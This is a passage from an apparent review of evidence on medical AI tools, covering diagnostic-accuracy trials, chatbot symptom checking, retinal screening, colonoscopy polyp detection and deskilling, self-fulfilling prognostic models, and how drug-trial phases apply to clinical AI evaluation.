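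MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. Physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, and the control group took 206 seconds. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) shows that first impressions were correct in 22.2% of cases in the software group and 23.3% in the group using ordinary resources, so both groups improved by a similar amount.

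The software alone was right in 33.3% of cases, the same rate as the physicians who used it, and the control group did about as well with a search engine or a reference work. These figures don't fit well with Yesil Science's conclusion that the software's ability failed to carry over into the doctors' decisions, because the software itself showed little ability, at least in these three cases. It made too few catches for greater trust in it to have helped much.

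The physicians' confidence is more worrying, because with the software their average confidence in the diagnosis rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. The control group was also overconfident, so the software was not the only cause of the overconfidence. MedPage Today reported that exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance on the software, and that only 36% of its users found mistakes easy to fix. The time saved is still a benefit if doctors spend it on patients, but the trial did not track how they used it.

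An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had nearly the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources, and more accurate than the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287. Perhaps they spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, and so were better at separating good advice from bad. But the trials differed in their software and participants, so comparing them provides only weak evidence for this.

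### When the patient is the user

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before, or instead of, seeing a clinician. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and responded as if they were dealing with it at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

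When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

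In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some information was lost before any useful answer appeared. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models were also partly at fault. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

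The rest of the loss came after a model had suggested a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' full list. People without medical training had trouble picking out the good suggestions.

Data collection ran from August to October 2024, and the models tested are now well behind the best available. Newer ones may ask better questions and give more consistent answers, which could recover some of the early loss. Higher benchmark scores would be weak evidence of that, because Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. When they repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients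 named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. The scenarios that were hard for one group were also not reliably hard for the other. Only another study with people could show how much better participants do with newer models.

Professionals also miss some of the benefit a model could provide. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than either group. The participants in Bean and colleagues' own study were not ill, whereas a frightened person might write a fuller or more confused message.

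### Poor light and slow connections

A tool cannot help a patient if it produces no output for them. Google had this problem in Thailand with a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. They found that the system required better photographs than nurses could always take in clinics with limited resources.

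Developers have reason to set a strict image-quality threshold, because a blurred photograph can hide disease and lead to a wrong reading, but in a clinic that threshold can leave many patients without a result. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a prospective study at several Thai sites in which the system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images. Poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted workflows also affected the screening.

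If a tool gave no result for 39% of patients, and the rejections were spread evenly across all groups, the 60 catches in the table would drop to about 37 and the net gain from 2 patients to 1.2. The rejections may not be even, since eyes that are hard to photograph may also be more likely to have something wrong with them. An accuracy figure based only on readable images would not reflect the drop in catches or any unevenness in the rejections.

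Unreadable images also lead to extra referrals. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national programme, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. Of its 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. Referral is the safe response to an unreadable photograph, but some of these patients will have travelled to a specialist only because the first picture was too dark. Better lamps or more practice with the camera might help such a clinic more than a better model.

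### Loss of skill

Deskilling is a decline in what clinicians can do without a tool after a period of working with it. It matters most when the software is unavailable or wrong, but it can also inflate the tool's apparent benefit. Suppose that, after years of relying on a tool, clinicians working alone would miss 20 patients they would once have diagnosed, and the tool catches all 20. The number of patients diagnosed only because of the tool rises from 60 to 80, although clinicians could once have diagnosed the extra 20 without it.

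*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured how clinicians performed without AI after they had become used to it.

That study was *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software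 was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite a laboratory study in which people moved their eyes less while using polyp-detection software, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

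The study did not randomise doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important and notes that the study report does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomised to that group.

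The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, no higher than the 28.4% at the same centres before the software arrived. Earlier randomised trials had found an average increase of about 8 percentage points with such software. Loss of skill might explain part of the shortfall, but so might a lower rate of adenomas among the later patients. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but this also counts against rapid deskilling. A lapse of attention on days without the software seems more plausible than a loss of ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

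Other studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after its removal. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After its removal the share was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from the original share once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so these doctors showed no loss of skill and no clear lasting learning.

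*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without the software did not decline. It even improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived. Since doctors at this centre kept working both with and without the software, the result may not apply to a hospital that installs it in every room.

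*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without it found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The researchers matched patients rather than randomising them, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways, and experienced doctors seem less likely to miss invasive cancers than tiny polyps. But if the letter is right, a tool could raise the adenoma detection rate while making colonoscopy worse at preventing deaths from cancer.

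## When a better diagnosis or prediction improves health

The earlier calculation of a tool's net gain assumed that one in ten changed decisions alters a patient's outcome. The share is much lower for some tools, even when the software is right and the clinician acts on its output.

One reason a better diagnosis may not improve health is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real abnormality that would never have troubled the patient. Another is that earlier treatment may work no better than later treatment. If a cancer kills a woman at 68 whether doctors find it at 62 or at 65, the earlier diagnosis makes her a cancer patient for three more years without extending her life. Follow-up biopsies and operations can also cause complications.

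Suppose a tool finds 1,000 extra abnormalities, 2% of which would have caused serious illness. Treatment that prevents half of those illnesses helps 10 patients, for a net gain of 6 if follow-up seriously injures 4. If only 0.5% would have caused serious illness, treatment helps 2.5 patients on average, fewer than the 4 injured. The tool would score the same in an accuracy study in both cases, because the abnormalities are real.

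Genin and Grote point out that a correct diagnosis can have some value of its own, since it may spare a patient a long series of further tests. They add that a better accuracy measure would, in theory, distinguish disease that will affect the patient from disease that will not. In 2021, they judged that image-reading software could not make that prediction.

### Which polyps the software finds

Polyp detection in colonoscopy is a good example of the problem because researchers have run many trials of it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025), draws on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table gives the pooled results. An advanced adenoma is one that is large or looks more dangerous under the microscope.

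| Finding | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with at least one advanced precancerous growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with at least one polyp that is not precancerous | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In 10,000 examinations, the software would therefore help doctors find about 2,200 more adenomas, of which about 100 would be advanced. Nearly one in five of the adenomas that doctors found without the software was advanced, compared with roughly one in 20 of the extra ones. (The two averages come from different sets of trials, so these proportions are approximate.)

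Small polyps seldom become cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) quotes a clinical expert who said that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm do. According to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors must remove more than 2,000 polyps of up to 5 mm to prevent one case of bowel cancer. If these figures held for all 2,100 extra non-advanced adenomas, removing them would prevent one or two cancers.

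The evidence on more dangerous growths is mixed. NICE assessed each product separately and found no statistically significant gain for any of them in detecting advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot and can also become cancer. Single-product analyses include fewer patients and could miss a modest gain. The European pooled result for advanced growths was just significant (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.32). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combined 48 trials, also found that two products, ENDO-AID and GI Genius, may raise the detection of serrated lesions by 36% and 25%. Most of the extra growths the software finds are therefore small, but not all are trivial.

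Not every trial found a gain even in the overall detection rate. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people whose stool test had been positive. That rise came from very small adenomas and led to more intensive surveillance under US guidelines.

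### What makes a surrogate valid

These trials use the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate endpoint for bowel cancer, which is valid only if a change in the rate reliably predicts a change in bowel cancer. A correlation between the two is not enough, because an intervention may raise the detection rate without affecting cancer.

Patients of doctors who find few adenomas have a higher risk of bowel cancer after a screening colonoscopy. But the evidence comes from comparisons between doctors made before AI was in use. The clinical experts who advised NICE thought that better technique probably explained the link, since a doctor who inspects more of the bowel wall can find more polyps. Software that marks possible polyps on the screen does not show the doctor any more of the bowel, so the experts doubted that the link would hold when software raises the detection rate.

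Suppose that better technique and new software each raise the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, so each finds adenomas in 800 more patients per 10,000. With better technique, 200 of those 800 patients have an advanced adenoma, but with the software only 40 do. If one in 20 advanced adenomas and one in 2,000 other adenomas would have become cancer, better technique prevents about ten cancers and the software about two. A trial that measured only the detection rate would show the same result for both.

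The detection rate also counts each patient only once, so a doctor who finds one small adenoma and misses a large one gets the same credit as a doctor who finds both.

The direct way to validate a surrogate is to collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the patient outcome, then check whether trials with larger gains in the surrogate also had larger gains in the outcome. Researchers cannot do this yet for AI in colonoscopy, because none of the 44 trials measured cancer cases or deaths. There is a similar question about whether patients benefit when breast screening trials report that radiologists found more cancers with AI.

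### How three panels used the same evidence

No trial had measured the effect of polyp-detection software on cancer, so Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) estimated it with a simulation in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. They modelled groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. For every 10,000 people screened by colonoscopy, the model predicted that the software would reduce bowel cancers from 82 to 71 and deaths from the disease from 15 to 13. It also predicted that 635 more people per 10,000 would need surveillance (repeat colonoscopies because of what doctors had found), or about 58 for each cancer avoided. The model showed no significant difference in complications.

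The estimate of 11 fewer cancers is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 43 fewer to 21 more. In people who had a colonoscopy after a stool test, the predicted effects were smaller, at 5 fewer cancers and 82 more people under surveillance per 10,000. The ten-year limit may understate the benefit, because some small adenomas would take longer to become cancer.

A larger problem is that the model's link between adenoma detection and cancer comes from an observational study of doctors. Applying that link to AI assumes that adenoma detection is a valid surrogate there too, which is the point in dispute. If the small adenomas account for only one or two of the 11 cancers, the 100 or so extra advanced adenomas must account for the other nine or ten. That is possible, but NICE considers it uncertain whether the software finds more advanced adenomas.

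Three panels considered this evidence and reached three different conclusions:

- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way. Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, cite very low certainty about the effect on cancer, the burden of surveillance, and costs.
- A panel convened with the medical journal *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use. Its guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), argues that the benefits are small and uncertain while the burdens are likely to affect many patients.
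- The European society made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6, for screening and surveillance but not for patients with symptoms. The majority put more value on the chance of avoiding cancer than on avoiding extra examinations, anxiety and overdiagnosis.

The disagreement was mainly about values. Sultan, who led the American panel, also co-authored the *BMJ* guideline and the simulation. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, told GI & Hepatology News that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical" (The Hospitalist, 2025). Researchers could address part of the dispute by showing patients the modelled figures and asking what they would choose. The *BMJ* and European panels both had to infer what well-informed patients would choose, because the *BMJ* team had found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software.

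In March 2026 NICE took a middle course, allowing the English health service to use six products for four years while the companies collect more evidence, including rates of cancer after colonoscopy. Its economic analysis gave each product about a 50% chance of being good value. The plan is sensible if the studies do measure cancer, but four years is a short time to do that, and more data on detection rates alone would not settle the question. The AGA, which plans to update its guideline within one to two years, also wants research to focus on cancer after colonoscopy.

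### Accurate predictions that do harm

Software that predicts a patient's outcome poses a different problem, because the treatment decision can help bring that outcome about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can make patients worse off while its measured accuracy rises.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating all of these patients wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers use its past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have had shorter survival, so the model correctly gives them a worse prognosis, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so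 the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients radiotherapy was helping.

The table illustrates this example with invented numbers, using 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy does not change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing ones.

| | Before the model: all patients treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
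|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deaths within six months | 100 | 120 |
| Share of survivors whom the model expected to survive | 60 of 100, or 60% | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Share of deaths that the model expected | 60 of 100, or 60% | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The two shares are the model's sensitivity and specificity for survival, and the AUROC is their average because there are only two risk groups. The AUROC rises when twenty more patients die, because all twenty were in the group that the model predicted would do badly. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

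van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic in the model each have two possible values. Before the model, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so that one group gets the treatment and the other does not. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain.

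If doctors use a prediction model to reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment harms neither them nor patients with a poor prognosis, the model's AUROC stays the same or rises. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting or gives treatment to a group that the treatment harms. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so even an excellent validation study cannot rule out harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with rising AUROCs without assuming extreme treatment effects.

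A model can also improve health while its measured performance falls. Suppose a model identifies 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 would have a heart attack without a preventive drug, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 10 would. Doctors give the drug to the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The model has helped to prevent 25 heart attacks, but its AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar heart attack rates. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would be making a mistake. Fosset and colleagues describe a related problem with retraining, in which a sepsis model that prompts early treatment may learn from the resulting data that high-risk patients are at low risk.

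van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility casts new light on results such as the low AUROC of the first Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan. For it to explain much of that result, the alerts would have to have prevented sepsis in many of the patients they flagged. The Michigan study had no comparison group that could show this.

Calibration is more informative, but it can't separate benefit from harm. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive, so a calibration check would reveal a change. The heart attack model would fail the same check, because it predicts a risk of 40% and the actual rate is 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above, a model with perfect calibration both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as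 before, or their changes to treatment make no difference to outcomes. If engineers retrained the radiotherapy model, it would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and pass the check, but the harmful policy would remain in place.

We don't know how often this happens in practice. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, though doctors do use a prognostic score in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Real models use many characteristics, and past treatment usually varied from patient to patient, which the proof does not cover. The proof's definition of harm also considers only one outcome, but some patients with fast-growing tumours might accept a shorter life to avoid the side effects of radiotherapy, and the new policy could be an improvement for them.

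One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome both with and without the treatment. In the example, such a model would predict 60% either way for patients with slow-growing tumours. For those with fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so clinicians could identify the patients who would benefit. The hospital could not build this model from its own records because it had treated everybody. It would need data on similar untreated patients, preferably from a randomised trial. To test whether a prediction model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly chosen clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

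### When an accuracy study is enough

Some diagnostic tools don't need a new trial with patient outcomes. Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) argue in *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?* that accuracy studies suffice if a new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific. Doctors then treat the same kind of patients as before, and earlier trials have shown how the treatment affects them. The new test helps by sparing other patients a risky procedure or a false alarm.

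A more sensitive test finds extra cases, which may differ from the patients in earlier treatment trials. Lord, Irwig and Simes would then wait for a trial of treatment in the extra cases, unless there is good reason to believe that the new test finds the same range of disease or that treatment works equally well across the range.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with diabetes have eye disease that needs treatment. A human grader who reads photographs of their retinas finds 45 of them, and treatment saves the sight of one in ten, or 4.5 people on average. If software finds the same 45 with fewer false alarms, treatment still saves the sight of 4.5 people on average, and fewer people see a specialist needlessly. If the software finds 49, the extra four may not benefit from treatment at the same rate, because their disease may be milder. Even software with the same sensitivity as the grader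 could find a different 45, so researchers should compare which patients each method finds as well as how many.

Retinal screening software passes this test when it replaces a human grader and finds the same disease in the same photographs. Long before AI, randomised trials had shown that laser treatment prevents much of the severe vision loss from advanced diabetic retinopathy. Google's system in Thailand, which matched retina specialists, is a good candidate. But the argument covers only the photographs the system accepts. A clinic where it rejects many would need to show that those patients still get a diagnosis. The argument also assumes that patients who need treatment are as likely to get it as before.

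Polyp detection software is meant to find growths that doctors would otherwise miss. Most of the extra growths it finds are smaller than those doctors already find, so evidence that ordinary colonoscopy prevents cancer doesn't show how much the extra detections add to prevention.

Accuracy is the right thing to measure for software that classifies a polyp after the doctor has found it, because the software answers a question about that polyp that a pathologist would otherwise settle. It could let doctors leave a harmless polyp in place, or remove one without sending it to a laboratory. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* lists the European society's targets for polyps of up to 5 mm in the lowest part of the bowel. Leaving them in place requires a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. Removing them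 without laboratory analysis requires at least 80% for both.

The accuracy evidence for this use is still too weak. NICE found that some studies tested the software without a doctor's review, or reported only the polyps diagnosed with high confidence. Its experts were also concerned that some products class serrated lesions as insignificant. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports lower accuracy in the upper part of the colon, where these lesions are most common, and no consistent advantage over experienced doctors. Better accuracy studies, in which doctors use the software as they would in a clinic, could resolve these doubts without years of follow-up to count cancers.

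## How drug trial phases fit medical AI and where they do not

When a tool needs more than an accuracy study, researchers have to test it in use. Several groups have proposed testing medical AI in an order similar to the one used for drugs. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory, then in three phases of trials on people, and keeps looking for side effects after approval.

### What each drug phase is for

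In the laboratory phase, chemists and biologists look for a molecule with the right properties, such as binding tightly to its target, and test it in cells and animals. *Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on bringing machine learning into hospitals, compares this phase with testing an algorithm on stored records. Binding strength and AUROC describe the molecule or algorithm, not its effect on patients.

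In phase 1, people take the drug for the first time, usually a small number of healthy volunteers, so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and for side effects. Phase 3 is the confirmatory trial, a large and usually randomised comparison with the standard treatment. Phase 4 is surveillance after approval, which can detect harms too rare to show up in the earlier phases. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not occur in a trial of 3,000.

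Each phase can build on the last because the molecule stays the same. What the company learned about safe doses from the volunteers in phase 1 still applies to the patients in phase 3. If chemists altered the molecule between phases, the company would have to repeat the earlier tests, since even a small change can make a drug toxic.

### The phases applied to AI

Park and colleagues match AI to the drug phases one by one. The table below follows a single tool through their scheme. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, which is software for triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that doctors treat mainly with chemotherapy. At diagnosis, the software would predict whether a woman will respond to standard treatment, so that doctors could offer likely non-responders something else. The table's last column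 is an illustration.

| Phase | Purpose for a drug | Equivalent for AI, after Park and colleagues | The breast cancer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Find a compound and test it in cells and animals | Check the data, build the model and study what users need | Engineers train the model on past patients and ask oncologists when a prediction would help |
| 1 | Find a safe dose | Set thresholds and test whether users understand the output | Oncologists try the tool on made-up cases, and the team decides how low the chance of response must be before it labels a woman a non-responder |
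| 2 | Look for early benefit and side effects | Run a pilot with the intended users | A few oncologists use the tool at one hospital, and researchers record which treatment plans change |
| 3 | Compare with standard treatment | Run a large trial of care with and without the tool | A randomised trial compares survival between women whose oncologists have the predictions and women whose oncologists do not |
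| 4 | Watch for rare or late harms | Watch for drift and unexpected effects | The hospital checks the predictions again when standard chemotherapy changes |

Tsopra and colleagues number the phases differently. Their equivalent of phases 1 and 2 is a test on past patients from several hospitals, all followed for at least three years. Researchers compare each patient's predicted response to treatment with her actual response. Doctors don't see the predictions during this test, and no woman's treatment changes. A tool that has passed phase 2 in their scheme therefore has evidence only of technical performance, whereas in Park and colleagues' scheme doctors would also have used it in a pilot.

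Suppose the tool is tested on the records of 100 women who responded to standard treatment and 100 who did not. It labels 60 of the non-responders and 10 of the responders as unlikely to respond, and in future, women with this label would get an alternative treatment instead. If the alternative works for 20% of the 60 and half of the 10, 12 women gain and five lose. If it works for only 5% of the 60, three gain and five still lose. The records cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because all the women in them had the standard treatment first.

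*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (You et al., 2025) names its phases safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. The third phase goes further than a phase 3 drug trial, which often tests efficacy in carefully selected patients and leaves effectiveness in routine care for later. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists five other schemes, with between three and seven phases each. Readers therefore learn little from the label "phase 2" on an AI tool unless they know which scheme it comes from.

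The DECIDE-AI guideline covers the first small studies in which a tool's output affects real patients, and does not give this stage a phase number. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They compare this stage to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing. Reports should cover whether the tool seems useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it and what a larger trial would need.

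The experts treated the clinicians who use a tool as study participants, as well as the patients, because both affect the result. They made a comparison group optional because studies of this size can seldom show a difference in efficacy. They left out users' trust in the tool because the field has no accepted way to measure it, but they consider it essential for deciding when a later trial should start collecting data. If doctors ignore a new alert for two months and then begin to rely on it, a trial that includes data from the first day will underestimate the alert's later effect.

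DECIDE-AI tells researchers what to report, and following it does not make a study a good one.

### Surgery as a closer model

The DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about whether developers may change a tool during a study. They concluded that changes are acceptable at the early stage if the team makes them safely and reports them openly, because the aim is to find a good version that can stay fixed for a large trial. They consider changes outside the protocol questionable in a comparative trial.

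Surgeons had already concluded that the drug pathway often suits surgery badly. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons. Like an AI tool, a new operation has results that depend on the person using it, and surgeons keep refining it during the first cases. Surgeons and patients may also have strong preferences, which makes random assignment difficult. The IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study), first published in 2009, was a response to these problems.

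In the development stage (2a), surgeons operate on a few selected patients and document how the procedure changes until it is stable. In stage 2b, several centres use the procedure and follow their patients, and sometimes run a small trial to see whether a large one is feasible. Stage 3 compares the stable procedure with standard treatment, typically in a randomised trial, and stage 4 uses registries to follow patients.

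*Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* shows stage 2a in practice. A Dutch team divided the new operation into four parts, assessed each part after every operation, and recorded what to improve the next time.

A hospital could introduce a sepsis alert in the same way. The team might find in the first two weeks that doctors rarely respond to alerts at night, send those alerts to nurses instead, and then raise the alert threshold because the nurses get too many. If the team logs each change and keeps the results from before and after it separate, a later trial can test the version that worked best.

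*Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* describes the early stages of IDEAL as preparation for a confirmatory trial, so the framework does not replace that trial. Surgeons have not widely adopted IDEAL, and *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* notes that users must judge for themselves which stage a procedure has reached.

IDEAL also assumes that the procedure will eventually stop changing. An AI company may have good reasons to keep improving its product indefinitely, and a single update can reach hundreds of hospitals overnight, while a modified operation spreads as surgeons learn it. IDEAL therefore seems a good guide to a tool's first months in a clinic, but less so to the years after that.

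### Which parts of the analogy hold

As in drug trials, the first trials of a medical AI tool should involve few patients, so that few are hurt if it does unexpected harm. Before anyone acts on the tool's output, developers can also test it on past patients' records and then run it in a silent trial. A drug company can do neither, and Vasey and colleagues, comparing the two pathways, mark offline validation as a stage that only AI has. However, AI has no good equivalent of the healthy volunteer. If a sepsis alert does not go off for a healthy person, that shows very little about the tool, so developers rely on simulated cases instead.

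Medical AI trials can also escalate in stages, as drug trials do with the dose and the number of people, but the stages need to account for the software's authority as well. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible surgical action. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* similarly recommends matching the stages to the possible consequences and whether staff can reverse them. By this standard, software that drafts a note for a nurse to check could start on a whole ward, while software that changes a drug infusion by itself should start with a few closely watched patients.

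Surveillance is at least as important for AI as for drugs. Park and colleagues compare an AI tool to an antibiotic, which can lose its effect as bacteria become resistant even though the drug has not changed. A model can similarly lose accuracy when the patient population changes, and the model itself can also change.

Dose finding fits medical AI much less well. The nearest equivalent is choosing an alert threshold. A safe dose depends mainly on the human body, so it applies in most hospitals, but the right threshold depends on how common the disease is and how many staff can respond. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds in four health systems. A lower threshold also affects everyone on the ward, whereas a drug dose affects mainly the patient who takes it, because nurses checking false alarms have less time for other patients.

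Medical AI is rarely a fixed product. By June 2022, companies had resubmitted improved versions of eight products for detection, diagnosis or triage to the FDA, according to *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*. A company can agree some changes with the regulator beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, but the agreement does not show that an earlier trial result applies to the new version. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme. When a system keeps learning, researchers may have to repeat several phases at once, so the phases no longer form a sequence.

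An AI tool's effect is also likely to vary more between sites than a drug's. Patients respond differently to a drug, but every hospital receives the same tablets. A model's inputs vary with the scanner, the laboratory and how staff fill in the record, and its effect varies with how staff respond to its output. Suppose a tool prevents four deaths per 1,000 patients in each of three hospitals and none in a fourth. The average of three deaths prevented per 1,000 differs from the effect in all four hospitals and is a poor prediction of the effect in a fifth.

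A drug company can expect to sell a successful molecule for many years, which helps pay for a phase 3 trial. An AI company has less time to recover the cost. If a trial takes four years and the company replaces its model every 18 months, the tested version will be two versions out of date by the time the results appear.

### Clearance by similarity

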